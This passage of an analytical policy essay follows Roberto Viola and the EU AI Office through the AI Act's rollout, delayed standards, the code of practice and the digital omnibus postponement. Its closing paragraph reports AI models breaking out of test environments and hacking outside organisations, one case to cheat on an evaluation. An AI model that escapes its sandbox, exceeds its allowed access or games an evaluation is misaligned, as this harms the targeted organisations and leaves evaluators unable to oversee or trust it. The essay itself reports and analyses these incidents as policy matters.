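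A regulator needs access to a model because the developer's documents cover only the tests the developer chose to run. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model can write dangerous malware. If its staff ask the public version and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards worked against that request, but not whether the model has the skill. The skill matters because someone will eventually find a way around the safeguards. To test for it, staff need a version without safeguards, time to try many approaches, and perhaps permission to train the model further. They need all this before release to prevent harm. Developers have some good reasons to be reluctant, since wider access makes a model easier to steal and testing can delay a launch.

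The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, request access to it, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers did not start until August 2026, so for its first two years the Office had to rely largely on companies' goodwill. Even afterwards, a company could offer poorer access than the testers wanted or keep its newest model out of Europe. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), Commissioner Margrethe Vestager said at the Office's launch that it would test models "together with developers". This depended on cooperation that Viola had doubted four weeks earlier.

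### "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed"

Euronews published its interview with Viola on 5 September 2024, five weeks after the Act entered into force. Armangau asked what more the EU needed to do about AI. Viola began with computing power and "AI factories", where startups, researchers and established companies would work around the EU's supercomputers. He then said no additional AI regulation was needed, because the Act was "very comprehensive" and the priority "for the time being" should be to enforce existing rules.

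In context, this was a defence of the Act. Viola was ruling out another law on top of it. He was not saying that the EU had regulated too much, and he did not suggest changing or delaying anything. He can't have meant that all rule-making was over, since the Act could not work without the standards, guidelines and code of practice that others still had to write. "Enforcement first" was also mostly a plan for the future. The Act's first bans would not apply until February 2025, so in September 2024 his department could enforce the platform laws but not the AI Act.

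Viola's aims for international cooperation were more modest than in January, when he had called for binding rules among like-minded countries. He now described good working relations with foreign AI safety bodies, above all the American one, and hoped for a coalition that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. These bodies could help with the problem of access, since they were learning how to test advanced models. The British and American institutes, however, were not regulators and depended on agreements with companies, so they could share methods with the AI Office but could not compel a developer to give it access to a model.

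Viola was most cheerful about recruitment. He said he had expected to struggle to find skilled people, but the Commission had received hundreds of applications, and he joked that people wanted to work on the "right side of the force". The number is believable, as Sioli had spoken of more than 500 in May, but it is weak evidence that the Office could hire the specialists it most needed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that two rounds of hiring in 2024 had produced 27 technology specialists, some of them very strong. It also reported that in 2025 the Office still lacked a head of safety and a lead scientific adviser, two vacancies Viola did not mention.

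Elsewhere in the interview he said that AI rules had to be "straightforward yet effective", and he spoke of "streamlining and simplifying" cybersecurity law. He admitted that Europe's digital industrial revolution "hasn't clicked yet". He described the previous five years as a time for setting rules, and said the next five would be crucial for refining that work and using it to make Europe more competitive.

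## Arguing for simpler rules and later deadlines, 2025 to 2026

In September 2024 Viola wanted to enforce the existing rules. Six months later, at a talk in London, he said the Commission could simplify parts of the AI Act after consulting industry. Hersey (2025), in *EU AI project will 'fall apart' without standards, Viola says*, also reported his warning that the EU's plans for AI would fall apart without standards. He was happier with the number of organisations and member countries that had joined the EU's efforts to link AI projects.

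Viola is not on record as asking for a delay that day. The main high-risk duties were still more than 16 months away, and late standards were as good a reason to press the standards bodies to work faster as to postpone the deadline. The standards were still unfinished that autumn, and the Commission then cited their lateness as a reason to postpone the deadline.

### What a company does without a standard

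The software firm from the earlier example has to comply by August 2026. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify what error rate the firm's hiring tool may have, which groups of applicants to compare, or how big a difference between them counts as bias. The firm needs these answers early because they determine what data it collects and how it builds and tests the product.

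If there is a standard, the firm runs the tests in it, keeps the results and signs its declaration of compliance, and the law presumes that it complies. Without a standard, the firm chooses its own tests and probably pays a lawyer to argue that they satisfy the law, but it signs the same declaration and risks the same fines. A standard that comes out six months later may describe different tests, and the firm may have to start again.

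Publishing the standards just before the deadline would not have helped much. EAIF (2025), a lobby group for AI start-ups, pointed out that even standards finished in the first half of 2026 would leave companies only a couple of months to apply them.

National governments were late too. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for MEPs, lists the slow appointment of national authorities and the missing standards among the causes of delay. Brando Benifei told national MPs in April 2026 that by March only eight countries had named the authority that was to serve as their central contact point, though they had been required to do so since August 2025. Keuten (2026) recorded his remarks for the Belgian parliament in *Le règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*. Firms in the other 19 countries had no official contact point to ask if they were unsure about a hiring tool.

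### The code of practice and the question of a pause

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models was due in May 2025, but the Commission received the final version only on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others.

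Benifei and several other MEPs, including Axel Voss and Michael McNamara, complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risks. They also objected that most model providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. Andrews also quotes Benifei in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as saying that providers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. Benifei wanted companies to sign it, even though he thought it was weaker than it should have been.

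CCIA, the trade body that had welcomed Viola's appointment in 2015, complained instead that the code was too prescriptive and said companies needed more time. The Commission said at the time that it would not delay enforcement.

The AI Office, which is part of Viola's department, had organised the drafting of the code, so the MEPs' complaint was partly about his staff. Viola is not known to have commented publicly on the code. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen spoke for the Commission and invited all providers to sign it.

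In September 2025, calls for a pause grew louder. Some businesses wanted a two-year "clock-stop", and Mario Draghi suggested that the Commission consider a pause. On 22 September LIBE, Parliament's civil liberties committee, asked Yvo Volman, DG CONNECT's director for data, about the idea. Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that Volman said there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act". When MEPs asked whether this also ruled out a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted to help companies make the rules work in practice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His answer was accurate but left a partial pause possible, and Politico was already reporting that the Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months for high-risk systems.

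Viola spoke in the Parliament building ten days later, at a media conference organised by the Connact platform rather than before a committee. He called for the EU to "move forward on the implementation" of the AI Act. He was "very concerned" about diverging national laws, though he promised to examine them calmly. Most of his speech was about journalism and money. He said AI agents would soon choose much of the news people saw, and Europe should not repeat its mistake of underestimating what the web would do to newspapers. Eunews' *Rules are not enough, we need public and private investment* (2025) quotes him as wanting Europe to "play the game and not just be the referee", by training its own AI and investing in large computing centres. Seven weeks later, the Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that most companies were waiting for.

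### The omnibus and the "plot theory"

The Commission published its digital omnibus on 19 November 2025. One part, the AI omnibus, would amend the AI Act, and another would amend laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Under the AI omnibus as proposed, duties for the listed high-risk uses would begin once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest, the date reported in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

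Viola's subordinates again explained the omnibus proposal in Parliament. His deputy, Renate Nikolay, answered questions at a LIBE hearing on 26 January 2026, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, presented the proposal to the IMCO-LIBE working group on 4 February, according to the European Parliament. Viola is not known to have appeared before a committee on the omnibus. He defended it in interviews, where MEPs could not question him.

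The first interview was with Euractiv in February 2026. According to a summary of the interview, Viola said that the original high-risk deadlines were unfair to European companies and that start-ups needed lawyers before they could begin. He called the idea that the omnibus served American firms a "plot theory".

Viola's remark about lawyers is his strongest, because it follows from the missing standards. Google can pay people to work out what "appropriate" means, but a company with twelve employees probably can't. His claim about unfairness needs more support, because American companies faced the same deadlines and he had said in Lugano that anyone selling in Europe had to follow European rules. He may have meant that late standards hurt small companies most and that European AI companies tend to be small. That is a good reason to wait for the standards, but it doesn't justify every other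 change in the package.

The "plot theory" was a serious accusation from people who had read the proposals closely. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, compared them article by article with the demands of large technology companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) reproduces their claim to have found "Big Tech's fingerprints". At the January hearing, McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI omnibus, said many of the changes mirrored requests from American companies. He asked whether EU laws would now last only until a powerful lobby or foreign state objected.

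Similar wording does not prove who persuaded whom, and many Europeans also wanted a delay. EAIF did, and so did DIGITALEUROPE in *AI omnibus* (2026), although this trade association has American as well as European members. It criticised the Commission for bundling an obviously necessary delay with amendments too modest to simplify much. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also supported the core aims, according to the European Commission's reply to it, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

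But calling the suspicion a plot theory was a poor answer, because President Trump had openly threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose technology rules hit American companies. At the hearing, the Spanish MEP Juan Fernando López Aguilar asked for a record of the reasoning that had led the Commission to revise a law not yet fully in force. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that Nikolay replied that the Commission had consulted for months, listened to European businesses and acted on Draghi's report on competitiveness. Nikolay also argued that the missing standards showed the Act would run into trouble if nobody dealt with them now. Her reply explains the delay fairly well but leaves open how much American pressure affected the rest of the revision.

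### Who gains from a delay

The critics' economic argument was that large, established companies would benefit most from the omnibus. This is only partly true for the makers of the biggest AI models, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose AI models. Google and OpenAI gain from the delay to the high-risk rules only where they also sell high-risk systems.

The argument is stronger for companies that already have such systems on the market. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on sale before the duties began, until their makers change the design significantly. Delaying the start date therefore exempts more products. A company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 can keep selling it under the old rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, while a start-up that launches a competing tool in 2028 must meet every requirement from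 the first day. Viola presented the delay as a help to start-ups, and it does help those that are selling now, but it may disadvantage those that come later.

The loss is more definite for the people these systems assess, who must wait longer for the Act's protections. In a legal analysis of the final text, Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) note that the postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements and the duties of the companies involved. The supermarket chain from the earlier example has 16 more months before the Act requires it to tell applicants that software is ranking them or to have a competent person oversee the software. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but applicants can't easily use them against a system they don't know about.

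Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued more harshly that the Commission was sacrificing protections for individuals out of "AI FOMO", a fear of missing out on growth that AI might not bring. Hopes of growth clearly mattered to the Commission and to Viola, who had worried about Europe's productivity since at least 2023. But the standards were also late, so those hopes don't fully explain the Commission's position.

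### Five billion euros and more testing

Viola gave his longest published defence of the omnibus on 7 May 2026 to The Parliament, a Brussels magazine that is not part of the European Parliament. Puggioni (2026), in *How the EU's digital omnibus could boost SME investment*, began with the objection that such packages create more uncertainty than they remove. Viola replied that their purpose was to "reduce uncertainty and cut red tape" and that the Commission would ensure this in the negotiations. At the time, the high-risk duties were due to apply in less than three months, and companies still didn't know whether that date would change. More changes might follow, since the Commission was also planning a broader "digital fitness check" of its laws for early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

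Viola made a better point when he said that companies worried less about cost than about "unclear interpretations by different authorities". If he was right, a delay would give the authorities time to agree but would not make them do so. Changing who supervises would help more, and the Commission had proposed giving the AI Office a larger share of the supervision. In *AI Act Omnibus*, Szczepanski (2026) described resistance to this in Parliament, where some saw it as an attempt by the Commission to extend its own powers.

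The magazine's introduction says that harmonising rules and reducing administrative work could save up to €5 billion by 2029. In the interview, Viola attributes the €5 billion to a single reporting system, through which a company would submit information once instead of to several authorities. The Commission had used the same figure for its whole digital simplification package, so the introduction is probably more accurate. Under either interpretation, the figure does not show what companies would save through changes to the AI Act. The reporting system is in the part of the omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which was still a proposal in late November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

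The omnibus extended regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing to AI that companies build into products, a change to the AI Act that Viola called "crucial". Real-world testing lets a company try a high-risk system outside a sandbox, in the conditions where people will use it. Viola had recommended sandboxes to MEPs in 2018. They suit his argument about start-ups because a small company gets advice from the authority that will later judge it.

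Someone still has to run the sandboxes. At the April meeting with Benifei, the Belgian MP Dieter Keuten complained that politicians used the word "sandboxes" mainly to attract attention in announcements, and that Belgian politicians were still studying whether to set one up. Benifei said some countries had begun pilot projects. Start-ups in other countries would gain little from the wider right to use a sandbox until their own country opened one.

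Puggioni also asked how to understand the Commission's "shift toward deregulation" and whether the end of the Trump era might reverse it. Viola neither accepted nor rejected the word "deregulation". He called the partnership with the United States "fundamental" and then discussed competitiveness, investment and computing infrastructure. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for IMCO, had separated the package's administrative simplification from its more substantive changes, a distinction he could have used. Filing one report instead of three is simplification, but starting a duty 16 months later does not make the duty simpler.

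"Simplification alone is not enough", Viola said, and he asked for more investment in innovation and more financial support for growing companies. He had said much the same about rules at the media conference. In the May interview he left out the people affected by high-risk systems, as he and Sioli had in their 2021 article.

### New dates and new powers

Parliament had adopted its position on the AI omnibus that spring by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, so the doubts in LIBE had not turned into much opposition. MEPs still added the ban on "nudifier" apps. They also replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, companies will face a deadline without them, as they did in 2025.

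The member countries gave their final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Duties for the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

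Viola's own public remarks that summer were about international issues. On 24 June he warned that American limits on access to the most advanced AI models could make Europe more defensive, because Europeans would fear that a critical technology could be "switched on and off" from abroad. This was a broader concern than the one he had raised in 2024 about regulators' access to models. *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that he still wanted cooperation with the United States.

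In Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the United Nations held its first meeting of all members on AI governance, and Viola delivered the EU's statement. He was speaking for 27 governments as well as the Commission, so the statement is weak evidence of his own views. He repeated his old argument that people adopt AI only if they trust it, and described the EU's "uniform risk-based AI rules" without mentioning that the EU had just agreed to postpone many of them. He also criticised governments for making decisions "based on projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure" (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Critics of the omnibus had made almost the same complaint about the Commission.

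On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, so it no longer had to rely only on companies' goodwill for access to the models. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission therefore got at least some of the centralisation it wanted, though national authorities still supervise systems such as a small firm's hiring tool.

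The Office was better prepared than in 2024, when outside researchers complained that it had no lead scientific adviser. It now had one, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who works on the safety and control of AI systems. A panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time, and employees of AI companies had a secure channel for reporting violations.

Staffing was still limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies. These may be largely the same people. At the end of August the Office advertised for 40 more, including engineers, lawyers and researchers on the social effects of AI. De Biase (2026), in *L'AI Office si rafforza*, saw this as a sign of new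 momentum, though he co-wrote Viola's book and was perhaps sympathetic. If the recruits add to the existing staff of about 140, the Office will pass the 150 that Viola forecast in 2024. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, nevertheless reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

By then the Office had a difficult first case. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The doubt arises because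 the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. In Lugano, Viola had trusted a vigilant community and a committee of experts to catch AI that escaped human control. He is not known to have commented publicly on the investigation.
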